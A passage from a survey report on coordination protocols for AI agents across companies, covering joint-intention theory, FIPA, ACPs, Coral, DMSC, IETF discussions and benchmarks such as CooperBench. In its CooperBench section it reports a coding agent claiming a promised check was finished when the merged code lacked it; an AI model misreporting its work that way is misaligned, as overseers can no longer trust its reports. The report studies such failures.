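- they mutually believe that each has at least a "weak goal" of p, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p has happened, that it never will, or that their reason for wanting it has gone.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, or if it has privately found that p is already achieved or impossible and wants everyone to know. So a member who discovers that the plan has failed may stop working on it but must still tell the others.

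This duty would have saved the yoghurt on the way to Zurich. If the assistant, the carrier, the broker and the insurer had been jointly committed to an insured delivery on the original dates, the broker's agent would have had to report to all of them that the customs slot had moved. But the four companies were not a team in this sense. The insurer wanted the load to arrive safely so that it would have nothing to pay, but once the load had spoiled, it benefited from its policy not applying.

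Mutual belief is also hard to reach. It requires that each agent believes p, believes that the other believes p, and so on without end. If the carrier sends a notice over a connection that may fail, it needs an acknowledgement from the insurer. The insurer then can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and no finite number of further messages removes the doubt. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. Singh objects that this assumes away the problem that would test the theory on a real network. A practical substitute is an expiry date agreed at the start, which Levesque and colleagues mention as a way out of a commitment. For example, the agents could agree that the truck stays put if nobody has confirmed by 16:00, a deadline each of them can check against a clock.

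SharedPlans, a theory by Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, says more about the plan itself. Their main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make dessert together. They need:

- a recipe that both know and accept, although it may still be incomplete;
- an intention on each side that the whole dinner succeeds;
- an intention on each side that the other succeeds with his or her part;
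- a plan for each part, made by one person or by both.

The theory allows agents to be somewhat opaque to each other, since Kate does not have to know how Dan makes lasagne. But they can't both use the same pan at once, and whoever notices a clash has to raise it. If a step turns out to be impossible, they revise the recipe together. So besides reporting failures, teammates must avoid getting in each other's way and care whether the other person's part works.

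For the shipment, the recipe would have included the link between the insurance policy and the departure time, so the carrier's agent would have had that information before it accepted a new date. This would have required the food company to share some of its insurance terms with the carrier. That seems a small drawback in this case, though a company might refuse if the terms revealed the value of its goods.

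It is much less clear that a carrier would intend the broker to succeed. Grosz and Kraus also cover work that a group contracts out, as when Kate and Dan hire someone to redo their floors. A carrier is more like that contractor than like a member of the group.

Philosophers disagree about what holds a team together. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* contrasts accounts based on intentions with those of Tuomela and Gilbert, in which an agreement to act together also creates obligations. The difference matters to companies because, if the carrier changes its mind, an intention no longer binds its agent, but an obligation still does, and the food company can point to it.

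### Working with strangers

All of these methods assume that agents have agreed on something in advance, even if only on what a bid means. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues asked how an agent could work well with teammates it has never met, without any prior agreement. They called this ad hoc teamwork and compared it to a pick-up game of football among strangers.

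They also proposed a way to compare two candidates as ad hoc teammates. A researcher draws a team at random from a pool of reasonably competent agents, replaces one member with the first candidate, and scores the team on a task. The researcher repeats this with the second candidate in the same place, then with many other teams and tasks. The candidate whose teams score higher overall is the better ad hoc teammate.

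Ad hoc teamwork resembles the situation of opaque agents, because the newcomer learns what its teammates can do from their behaviour, without access to their code or plans. Similarly, the food company's assistant could notice that a certain carrier usually arrives an hour late and book later slots for it. But it would see only task states, messages and results, and might need several late deliveries to spot the pattern. Ad hoc teamwork also assumes that the teammates want the same outcome. If the assistant adapts to a carrier's lateness, it helps the carrier but gives it one less reason to improve.

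Agents that are new to each other may also know several protocols and have to choose one. Quenum and Aknine's 2005 paper *Enabling Agents to Dynamically Select Protocols for Interactions* proposes that agents make this choice at run time instead of leaving it to their programmers. The agent with a task lists the protocols that would suit it and the agents that could take part in each. In the paper's example, an agent needs a document and has seven possible partners. Five can use a step-by-step problem-solving protocol and four can use a simple request, so the agent tries the problem-solving protocol first. It describes the protocol to a partner, which either declines or lists the roles it is willing to play, in order of preference. The first agent then assigns a role or ends the selection.

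This joint method requires agents to trust each other, to reveal their preferences and to describe protocols in the same formal notation. For agents that don't meet these conditions, Quenum and Aknine offer an individual method. The first agent picks a protocol by itself and sends the opening message. The receiver looks for a role that begins with such a message and tries it. The two may have picked incompatible roles, so each checks incoming messages for the wrong structure or content.

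ANP's meta-protocol is more ambitious, since its agents can invent a message format instead of choosing from a list. However, it does not cover the choice between ways of allocating work, which Quenum and Aknine's agents do make. Quenum and Aknine treat the contract net as clearly preferable to a direct request when time allows, because it finds the best contractor. That is true for the agent with the task, but a carrier would rather receive a direct request than compete with four others, so companies may disagree about the protocol for the same reason they disagree about the price.

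### Which assumptions hold between companies

| Theory | Honesty | Goals | Skills | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA-ACL | senders are sincere | may differ | no assumption | a common content language and vocabulary |
| Public commitments | not required if others can observe events | may differ | promises can fail, but publicly | common terms for conditions |
| Contract net | bids are accurate | one overall problem | each bidder describes its own | a common language |
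| Joint intentions | members report failure truthfully | shared | no fixed list | mutual belief is reachable |
| SharedPlans | members raise conflicts | shared, including each other's success | members can judge who can do what | a common recipe |
| Ad hoc teamwork | behaviour reveals ability | shared | learned by watching | no prior agreement |
| Run-time selection, joint method | agents trust each other | a common task | agents list the roles they can play | a common notation for protocols |

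Language models have made it much easier for agents to understand each other's terms, though a binding deadline should still have an exact definition. Agent Cards and ANP descriptions help agents find out what other agents can do, but the agents' owners write these descriptions themselves.

Shared goals are the hardest assumption to satisfy. A better model does not give a carrier the same goals as its customer, and it may help the carrier bargain more skilfully. The teamwork theories are therefore most useful inside one company, or among firms whose contract makes them all lose money when the joint job fails. Between other companies, the theory of public commitments needs the fewest changes. It can also include the most useful rule from joint intentions if each agent explicitly promises to report any change that affects the others.

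### Why FIPA's standards did not become general practice

Researchers used FIPA-ACL for years, but it never became the normal way for companies' software to communicate. Singh's analysis suggests that its definitions were at fault. Nobody could test whether a product complied with them, so the standard couldn't settle whose agent was wrong when two failed to work together. This may be because FIPA based the language on Arcol, part of the ARTIMIS system that France Télécom offered in a *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. Arcol was made for dialogue between a person and a computer, where it is reasonable to assume that the software is sincere and helpful. That assumption is less reasonable for agents acting for buyers and sellers.

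In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) put more weight on the fixed set of message types. Applications vary so much that the standard meaning of a type rarely fits, and developers add their own undocumented meanings. Two agents can then use the same FIPA message and misunderstand each other. The vocabularies inside the messages caused similar trouble, as Yuan and colleagues also noted.

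Another explanation is message overhead. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *µACP*, estimate that a FIPA-ACL message has at least 200 to 500 bytes of overhead, which is too much for small battery-powered devices. This can't be the main reason in ordinary business computing, because their comparison also gives A2A, MCP and ANP an overhead in the hundreds of bytes, and companies have adopted A2A and MCP anyway.

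FIPA also warned in its 2002 standard that using it might infringe patents, and advised implementers to obtain any licences they needed. The warning may have put off some cautious companies, but there is little evidence that it determined whether the standard was widely adopted.

Lack of demand probably mattered more than any of these. In 2002 few companies had agents that could do useful work for outsiders, and those that wanted to connect their systems could use ordinary web services, with an engineer to write each connection. A2A's early support is evidence for this explanation. Companies backed it although it doesn't define what a promise or a proposal means, so they evidently didn't insist on sound definitions when they had agents from several suppliers and wanted to connect them.

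If lack of demand was FIPA's main problem, its history is only weak evidence against a new coordination standard, because the demand now exists. Singh's objection would still apply to any new standard that defined messages by what an agent believes. Chopra and Singh recommend that developers define message types for each application and express their meaning through commitments.

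## Designs for a coordination layer, and their reception by standards bodies

Chopra and Singh would leave the rules of joint work to each application. Other researchers and companies want general rules that any team of agents could use, for jobs as different as shipping yoghurt and booking a restaurant. Agent Collaboration Protocols (ACPs), from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, puts the user's agent in charge of a group of agents. Coral brings agents together in shared conversations and pays them for their work. Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC), which several telecoms companies support, would involve the network itself.

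Standards bodies have been more cautious. The IETF chartered a working group on agent discovery in October 2026, but limited it to finding an agent and excluded all later communication.

### ACPs: a group with a leader

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ACPs*, describe separate protocols for registering agents, discovering them, interacting with them and using tools. Two further protocols would handle logins, permissions and billing, and the monitoring of agents' behaviour. The interaction protocol contains most of the coordination. With it, the shipment to Zurich would go roughly as follows:

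1. A logistics manager asks the food company's assistant to get the yoghurt to Zurich. ACPs calls an assistant in this role a personal agent.
2. The assistant searches for agents that can help, and invites the carrier's, the broker's and the insurer's agents to form a group.
3. Each agent confirms and joins.
4. The assistant splits the job into transport, customs clearance and insurance, and sends each agent its part.
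5. The agents do the work. They may negotiate details with the assistant or with one another, and the assistant can ask the manager for more information if there is a problem.
6. The agents return their results to the assistant, which combines them and reports to the manager.

Without any negotiation, this takes 12 messages, because the assistant exchanges an invitation, a confirmation, a subtask and a result with each of the three agents. Three ordinary A2A tasks could take as few as six. The extra messages let the assistant check whether it has a full team before any agent starts work. If no insurer joined, for example, that would be clear before the assistant booked a truck.

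However, the carrier agrees to join before the assistant has divided the job, so it doesn't yet know what its part will be. In a contract net, by contrast, contractors get a description of the task before they bid. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues describe a different order, in which the system splits the task first and then matches each part to agents with the right abilities and quality of service. That order suits separate companies better, since a carrier can't price a job it hasn't seen.

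The workflow also has no step for an agent that declines the invitation or wants to leave later. Liu and colleagues allow developers to run the interaction over A2A or ANP. Over A2A, the carrier's agent could refuse by putting its subtask into the `REJECTED` state, while over ANP the agents would first have to agree on a label for a refusal. Two groups that both follow ACPs could therefore handle a withdrawal differently.

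The assistant holds the plan, but ACPs allows the broker and the carrier to negotiate directly, and the workflow doesn't require them to report what they agree. The change of date that left the yoghurt uninsured could therefore happen under ACPs too. The monitoring protocol, which is meant to cover status reports and exceptions, might suit a rule that the assistant must confirm any such change.

Asking the manager for help works when information is missing or when the food company has to choose between two options. It works less well when companies disagree, because the manager has no authority over the carrier or the insurer.

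ACPs relies on central institutions far more than A2A or ANP does. Trusted providers such as telecoms operators would issue each agent's identifier and tie it to the owner's identity. The agent would then register its abilities with a server that checks its identity and reviews its compliance. These servers form a tree under a root server. Liu and colleagues want highly trusted organisations, such as telecoms operators, to run them.

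Liu and colleagues criticise ANP for lacking access authentication and manageability. ANP agents can already prove their identities to one another, so they presumably mean that nobody controls admission to the network. An operator with that control could remove a fraudulent carrier for everyone at once, but could also exclude an honest one. Companies in different countries would all have to accept whoever ran the root server.

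The paper demonstrates ACPs with a restaurant booking in which several agents collaborate. A demonstration can show that the parts of a design fit together. To test whether the extra protocols improve results, researchers would need to compare the same models on the same tasks with and without the protocols, including tasks in which an agent refuses, fails or changes a date.

### Coral: shared threads and payments

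*Coral Protocol* (Georgio, Forder and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier efforts such as A2A each address only part of the problem. Coral is a broader infrastructure built on MCP servers. Developers use modules called Coralizers to connect existing models, tools and data to it. Agents can then advertise their abilities and join teams in which each member has an authenticated identity, an assigned role and controlled access to data.

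Coral's agents communicate in persistent threads, like colleagues in a workplace chat. Each message mentions the agents it is meant for, so they don't have to keep checking for new messages. The food company could open one thread for the shipment and add the carrier, the broker and the insurer. All four companies could then discuss the job in one place, which A2A's separate tasks did not allow.

A thread would probably have made the Zurich failure less likely, but its value depends on whom the agents mention. If the broker's agent wrote that the customs slot had moved and mentioned only the carrier, the insurer's agent might not be prompted to read the message. Controlling access to data would also help, since the insurer needs the departure time but not the price of the truck.

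Coral also has a payment service, so agents can earn money for their contributions. Liu and colleagues expect agents to bill one another as well, possibly based on results. Payment gives a carrier a reason to finish a job, but withholding a fee of 2,310 euros would not compensate the food company for a truckload of spoiled yoghurt. The companies would still need a contract that makes the carrier liable for the loss.

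Coral, which Georgio and colleagues call a protocol, resembles a platform in that it manages all communication between the agents that use it, whereas two A2A agents can communicate directly. Coordination therefore depends on a running service as well as a message format. Companies that share a thread have to agree on who runs the service and what happens if it fails. Coral can also record activity on a blockchain, which would make it harder for a participant to alter the history later.

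Coral's worked example is a software-testing application. All the agents in such a job would usually belong to one company, or at least work for one client, so it is a much easier case than a shipment in which the insurer and the customer may end up in dispute.

### DMSC: coordination through network gateways

Telecoms companies have proposed giving the network a part in coordination. In March 2026, Aijun Wang of China Telecom presented *DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration)* to the IETF. DMSC would connect agents in different managed domains, such as those of separate network or cloud operators, through agent gateways (Wang, 2026). A gateway is a system at the edge of a domain that handles traffic entering and leaving it.

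The supporters Wang listed came from Huawei, Alibaba, IBM, ZTE, the ANP project and several Chinese research institutions. The list included a Jun Liu and the university that produced ACPs. The two proposals are similar in that an operator would manage the network on which agents collaborate. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture*, a draft by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), examines how the network's control and forwarding functions can "actively participate in agent collaboration".

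A gateway could usefully check identities, choose routes and block known attackers, and one operator could do this for thousands of small firms that lack the staff. It is less clear how a gateway would help when a departure date conflicts with an insurance policy. It would have to read both documents and determine how they relate, and the companies might not want an operator to do that. If they used ANP's end-to-end encryption, the operator couldn't read the documents. Telecoms operators also have a commercial interest in a design that makes their networks more than a carrier of other companies' data.

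### How the IETF took up the subject

The IETF develops standards in working groups, each with a charter that states what it may and may not standardise. Before chartering a group, it often holds a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where anyone can discuss whether there is a problem worth solving. The chairs may ask for a show of hands, but this isn't a binding vote. They confirm any consensus on a mailing list, and the IETF's steering group decides whether to approve the charter.

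By early 2026 several overlapping proposals on agents were competing for attention. *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration(DMSC)* (Wang, 2026) indicates that the IETF declined one request for a DMSC session. In March the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to coordinate the proposals. According to Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the session was meant to summarise the work under way inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could take on.

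At its July meeting in Vienna, the IETF split the subject across three sessions. Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) covered finding agents, Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) covered long-running sessions between them, and DMSC covered collaboration. According to the IETF slides for agentproto, only the DAWN and agentproto sessions were meant to lead to working groups. The DMSC session, which was closest to task-oriented coordination, was for discussion only. Its programme in the IETF record included talks on 6G mobile networks and the need for gateways.

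In January, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list that the proposed agentproto group wanted to produce a framework, a protocol for sessions, and a protocol for agents to work together on simple or complex tasks. By July, the stated scope covered only the framework and sessions.

### DAWN: a charter for finding agents

Participants in the DAWN session on 21 July disagreed about how far discovery should reach. A local search is fairly easy. Benjamin Schwartz gave the example of asking whether anything on the network can print a PDF, which existing standards may already handle. Finding any agent on the internet that can translate French into English is much harder, and Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery on that scale unsolvable. Eric Rescorla complained that the group planned to solve only a very easy problem.

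Participants also disagreed about trust. The proposal left it out, but Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that some agents a client finds on the internet could be malicious. Jari Arkko suggested avoiding the problem by covering only discovery from a known and trusted party. According to the notes published by the IETF (2026), the responsible area director, Éric Vyncke, insisted on a narrow scope and was unsure at the end whether a group would be formed.

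The IETF took comments on a draft charter for the DAWN working group until 31 August, and the group was active by 22 October. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers three settings: a local network such as a shop's, a single organisation, and cooperating parties that already trust each other. A client should be able to learn at least each agent's type, how to reach it, which protocols it uses and what services it offers.

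With such a standard, the food company's assistant could ask a carrier it already works with for a list of its agents. It could not use the standard to find the best carrier in Europe, because the charter excludes open-ended search, matching by meaning, ranking and selection. ACPs treats matching a task to agents' abilities as a central part of discovery, so it would still need its own method for doing this. The charter also excludes identity management, trust evaluation and all communication after the initial discovery. The standard would therefore give little help to agents that meet as strangers on the open internet, which ANP is meant to connect.

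DAWN's narrow scope may be why it has a charter. The draft charter, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), proposed submitting the protocol for approval in December 2027.

### agentproto: support for a group but not for its scope

The agentproto session on 23 July had 368 attendees, according to the IETF attendance list. Its organisers wanted a session layer between protocols (such as A2A and MCP) and the methods that move data across the internet.

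In the organisers' example, a business traveller tells an assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The assistant may have booked the hotel through another agent, which may have used a third, so the cancellation has to travel along the whole chain and stop only the work that concerns the hotel. The organisers also wanted agents to be able to pause a job, recover its context after a failure, rejoin later and detect loops. A tree of sessions would keep a fault in one branch from spreading to the others.

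A coordination layer like this would address some practical causes of failed coordination, but it would not settle who pays if a hotel refuses a refund.

At the end, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results come from IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
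| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

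Co-chair Orie Steele compiled these draft minutes with an AI agent from human notes, the chat and the slides. They could still contain mistakes in names and in summaries of what people said.

The answers on the scope and on forming a group seem to contradict each other. If everyone who rejected the scope also answered the question about forming a group, at least 68 of them voted to form it, because only 56 people did not. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete", so some participants may have rejected the scope only because they wanted to extend it. Others wanted it smaller. Most seem to have wanted a group at the IETF and expected to revise its charter later.

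More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement the protocols. Some who didn't offer to implement them may have colleagues who would, but the difference is still a poor sign for adoption.

### The objections to agentproto

Several participants doubted that a new layer was necessary. Mark Nottingham asked why it would be better to build context management into a protocol than to leave it to the programs at each end. Richard Barnes suggested that applications should handle the problem, and asked for an example of such a layer working in a simpler setting. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that A2A and MCP already handle sessions and context at scale, so their developers would need a reason to rebuild on something new.

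MCP's July 2026 version dropped protocol-level sessions, which could mean that agents can manage without them. Rosenberg instead took MCP's difficulty in combining sessions with large-scale use as evidence that a separate protocol is needed. Both readings are plausible. A company can easily include the state of a tool call in each request, but this becomes harder when four companies all have to know the state of the same job.

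Others agreed there was a problem but proposed a smaller solution. Ted Hardie wanted the charter to focus on passing context between several parties across trust boundaries. Brian Trammell suggested the smallest useful set of building blocks, perhaps an identifier that agents pass on and some simple rules for passing it. When Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already had a context identifier, Trammell replied that the group could define the identifier's meaning in a way that fits into A2A.

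This idea is modest but addresses a real gap. The companies in the Zurich shipment had no common identifier for it. With one, the broker's agent could at least have labelled the postponed slot as part of the same job. An identifier alone would not have informed the insurer, so the rules for passing on context would also have to specify who receives a change. Participants warned against sending everything to everyone, and Cullen Jennings suggested dividing the context into parts with separate permissions for each agent.

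Settling what an agent is authorised to do was harder still. Suresh Krishnan, another presenter, expected the OAuth working group to deal with this, but Kathleen Moriarty noted in the chat that people had found OAuth unsuitable. Stephen Farrell worried that agents would have to pass around very complicated authorisation information, and that nobody had built a proof of concept showing this could be done safely. He suggested waiting for one before deciding what to standardise.

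Dick Hardt described a related idea called a "mission", which ties many interactions to one goal. Hardie replied that a token linking a message to a mission should be separate from a token that authorises an action. In the Zurich shipment, the broker's request for a later truck could have included a valid mission token. If the carrier's software had treated that token as permission to change the date, the failure would have been more likely.

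Participants also disagreed about the proposed framework, a document explaining how the various protocols fit together. Yao and Liu (2026) had argued for one a month earlier in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*. They wrote that current protocols support basic tool access and messaging but lack the foundations for open, interoperable and resilient use across the internet, and they proposed a layered set of building blocks to fill these gaps. Hardie wanted to begin with the framework, while Farrell suggested dropping it. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody deployed, but thought writing one could reveal what was missing.

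Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and login credentials expire, but an auditor may need to know years later who was responsible for an agent's actions. In the spoiled yoghurt example, the insurer's lawyers would want to know which company changed the departure, even if its agent no longer existed.

### After the July meeting

The area director for agentproto, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. The approved DAWN charter names agentproto as an example of the working groups DAWN will coordinate with, which suggests that the IETF had formed the group by October or expected to. The agenda for an auditing session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco also listed agentproto as related work. Neither document confirms that agentproto has its own charter.

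The auditing session covered a subject close to Ihsanullah's question. Its agenda distinguished auditing from ordinary logging and set aside time for examples from consumers and from companies that use cloud services. A common audit record could help companies work out afterwards who changed a plan, but it would prevent a failure only if the prospect of being identified made companies more careful.

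MCP's developers are also considering some of the same gaps. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter*, agent-based systems currently leave delegation, lasting execution and multi-turn exchanges to "ad hoc conventions". The group responsible for the charter maintains MCP's support for long-running tasks and is assessing which of the remaining gaps need a protocol. The charter excludes an agent's internal choices about planning and orchestration.

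That boundary is sensible for a single agent, because a carrier should be free to decide how its software plans a route. But a plan that several companies share is not internal to any of them. The carrier can decide the truck's departure date alone until an insurance policy depends on it. After that, the insurer and the food company need a say in any change, or at least a warning.

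## Experiments with cooperative agents: the effect of the protocol and the difficulty of teamwork

The proposals for a coordination layer assume that agents fail at joint work even when they can exchange messages freely. Some researchers have tested how much the protocol matters by changing it while keeping the team and its tasks the same. Others have given agents a shared task, let them message each other freely, and compared the result with what one agent could do alone.

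### Four protocols, one team

Du, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora. Every team used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with the same prompts on the same computer. The researchers wrote each workflow once and changed only the adapter, the code that translates messages into a protocol's format. They measured performance on three jobs:

- Document questions: a planning model picks a team of up to eight agents, gives each a role and decides who sends messages to whom. The team then answers questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.
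- Queue: a coordinator hands out 1,000 short questions to four workers.
- Failures: eight agents in a ring each hold a piece of text and pass questions along until one finds an answer. Every two minutes the researchers shut down three of the agents, which then rejoin.

| | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions answered (average) | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Queue: mean response time (seconds) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
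| Queue: total time (minutes) | 40.45 | 40.28 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| Answers found before failures (%) | 14.74 | 14.76 | 14.88 | 14.91 |
| Answers found after failures (%) | 14.57 | 13.64 | 12.94 | 12.12 |
| Recovery time (seconds) | 8.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP to clear the queue, the largest difference in completion time. This gap reflects the difference in response time, since each of the four workers handles about 250 questions, and 250 responses of 9.66 seconds take just over 40 minutes. The difference between ACP and A2A was not statistically significant.

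In a fourth test, on security, ANP and Agora passed all five checks, while A2A and ACP passed three. The researchers had tightened Agora's settings, so its result partly reflects their changes. The results table also lists end-to-end encryption for A2A and ACP, although according to the paper's text both rely on ordinary web encryption.

### How much of the difference comes from the protocols?

The choice of protocol probably affects response time much less than the table suggests. Du and colleagues timed the adapters separately and found that, with four workers, each message spent 0.13 milliseconds in ACP's adapter and 4 milliseconds in Agora's. Yet Agora's responses took almost 3.5 seconds longer than ACP's, about 900 times the difference in adapter time. The fastest response took 0.24 seconds over ANP and 6.88 seconds over ACP, even though the same model was answering the same questions.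 The adapters may have queued requests differently, or some of the quick replies may not have been full answers.

The researchers repeated the queue test with GPT-4o and a Gemini model, and the protocols ranked in the same order. But the reported times of 0.1 to 4.1 milliseconds are far too short to include a model's answer, so the repeat seems to confirm only the ranking of adapter times, which were not the main source of delay.

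The failure test has a similar problem. Du and colleagues also built a router that chooses a protocol for each job or part of a job. In the failure test it chose A2A, and the agents recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds when the researchers selected A2A directly. Recovery times therefore differed by 18% between two runs with the same protocol, but by less than 1% across the four protocols.

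The paper is also inconsistent about retries. According to the main text, each adapter keeps its protocol's own retry and reconnection behaviour, but according to an appendix, the adapters switch this off and a shared layer handles recovery. If the appendix is right, the test could not measure how well each protocol recovers by itself. The percentages of answers found are also a rough measure, because the prompt told agents to report a find whenever their text was even loosely related to the question. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figures as a sign of whether messages still got through.

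Some adapters also omitted their protocol's distinctive features. Without an optional component, the Agora adapter sorts requests by keyword, so it lacks the negotiated formats that produced the savings in Marro and colleagues' trial. The A2A library was version 0.3.3, which predates the first stable specification. Comparing a second implementation of each protocol would help separate the protocols' effects from those of the adapters, but this was still only planned.

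The hardest result to explain is that teams using A2A answered 77% more document questions than teams using ACP. Du and colleagues attribute this to A2A's light messages, which suit work in turns. Light messages explain speed better than they explain correct answers, though replies that missed the 30-second limit on messages could have affected both.

The planning model divided the work and fixed the flow of messages before the agents used any protocol, so the test measured how well each adapter carried out a finished plan, not whether a protocol helps agents make or repair one. Du and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks, including MultiAgentBench (which covers joint coding, games and research), used a fixed way of communicating and so could not compare protocols.

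### The cost of opening a connection

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of a Hop*, looked more closely at where the time goes by comparing A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), an Ecma International standard in which agents mainly exchange ordinary language. In their test, one agent passes on a transcribed question, another uses a model to choose suitable Reddit communities, and a third searches them. The table shows how many milliseconds it took to pass the request to the search agent on an Apple M1 computer and a newer M3 Pro.

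| Software | M1: connecting | M1: total | M3 Pro: connecting | M3 Pro: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 2.56 | 7.24 | 2.64 | 7.55 |
| A2A (a2a-sdk) | 62.71 | 69.10 | 25.87 | 31.51 |
| A2A (a2a-sdk, connections cached) | 0.70 | 19.93 | 0.44 | 9.60 |
| A2A (python-a2a) | 7.36 | 30.84 | 11.92 | 35.21 |

Three ways of running A2A on the M1 took 20, 31 and 69 milliseconds. The protocol was the same, so the library and its settings explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues think the slow version fetched the Agent Card and created a new client for every request, though they did not confirm this in the code. An assistant that regularly calls the same carrier could keep the card and the client between requests. In a larger test with 200 queries on the M3 Pro, A2A with caching was slightly faster than NLIP on one of the two steps.

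These differences nearly disappeared once the test included a model doing real work. The whole pipeline took 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 781 with python-a2a and 859 with a2a-sdk. A food company would not notice an extra 60 milliseconds in a truck booking, but a system that makes thousands of tiny calls might. The researchers sent requests one at a time, so their figures may not hold under heavy load. They measured only speed, not whether either protocol helps agents get a job right.

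### One agent with tools, or several agents

*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares three designs of an application that answers questions about open-source software projects from four public data sources. In the MCP design, one agent calls four tool servers. In the A2A design, a coordinator passes work to four specialist agents, one for each source. The hybrid design uses keywords to send simple questions to the MCP design and complex ones to the A2A design. Each design answered 30 questions five times, for 450 runs in total, all with Claude Sonnet 4.

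| Questions | MCP | A2A | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: one source, one project | 8.9 s, $0.017 | 19.8 s, $0.016 | 10.6 s, $0.016 |
| Medium: several sources, one project | 30.3 s, $0.044 | 36.0 s, $0.052 | 34.8 s, $0.048 |
| Complex: several sources and projects | 51.8 s, $0.130 | 45.1 s, $0.079 | 45.9 s, $0.094 |

On complex questions, the single agent used 34,959 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and the team used 11,318. The single agent had to reread a growing set of tool results at every step, while each specialist read only its own. The team required 1,530 lines of code, compared with 706 for the single agent.

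The designs that Dobrovolskyi presents as a comparison of protocols also differ in how many agents they use and what each agent reads, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of A2A. A developer could run the same four specialists inside one program, without A2A, and would probably save most of the same tokens. A single agent could also save tokens by discarding old results. The experiment is still useful evidence for dividing up large research jobs. Every run finished, and the figures in the answers matched their sources, so there were no coordination failures to examine.

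### Two coding agents and one program

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agents have to work out for themselves how to coordinate. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same lines of code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's files, but they can send each other messages at any time. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and run tests for both features. The pair fails if the changes can't be merged or any test fails.

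Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent using the same model to add both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messaging did not close the gap, as success rates did not change significantly when Khatua and colleagues removed the agents' ability to send messages. Pairs that could communicate spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so and had fewer merge conflicts, but they mostly used messages to settle who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed its tests.

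The researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the merged program did not contain it.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down. For example, one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

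Other pairs built the same thing twice. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent warning its partner that adding both agents' code to one branch would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the other agent's part.

Successful pairs tended to make specific agreements that both sides confirmed, such as which agent would edit which range of lines. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs that began with a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. This doesn't prove that an opening plan prevents conflicts, since agents that plan early may be handling the task better anyway, but the pattern held at almost every level of difficulty.

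Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make commitments their partners can check, for example by pasting a function's exact definition into a message. Singh's public commitments are based on the same idea. The agents in CooperBench were as opaque to each other as two companies' agents would be, but their task was easier in one respect, because they shared the goal of making the merged program work.

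The absolute scores may be misleading, because a later study, described below, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could pass those, a score of 25% on the full set would correspond to about 35% on the rest. The comparison between one agent and two is more reliable, because both were tested on the same tasks.

### Many agents, each with part of the data

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for a calculation among 2 to 100 agents. In an easy task, each agent has some of the numbers and must report the largest number overall. A harder task is to sort all the numbers, for which any agent may need data from any other. The agents decided what to send and to whom. The 1,620 experiments covered every combination of 30 tasks, six team sizes, three channels and three models.

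The researchers also gave all the data to one agent. The next table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The amount of data grows with team size, so the single agent's success rate also falls further down the table.

| Size of team | Easy tasks: one agent | Easy tasks: team | Hard tasks: one agent | Hard tasks: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
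| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
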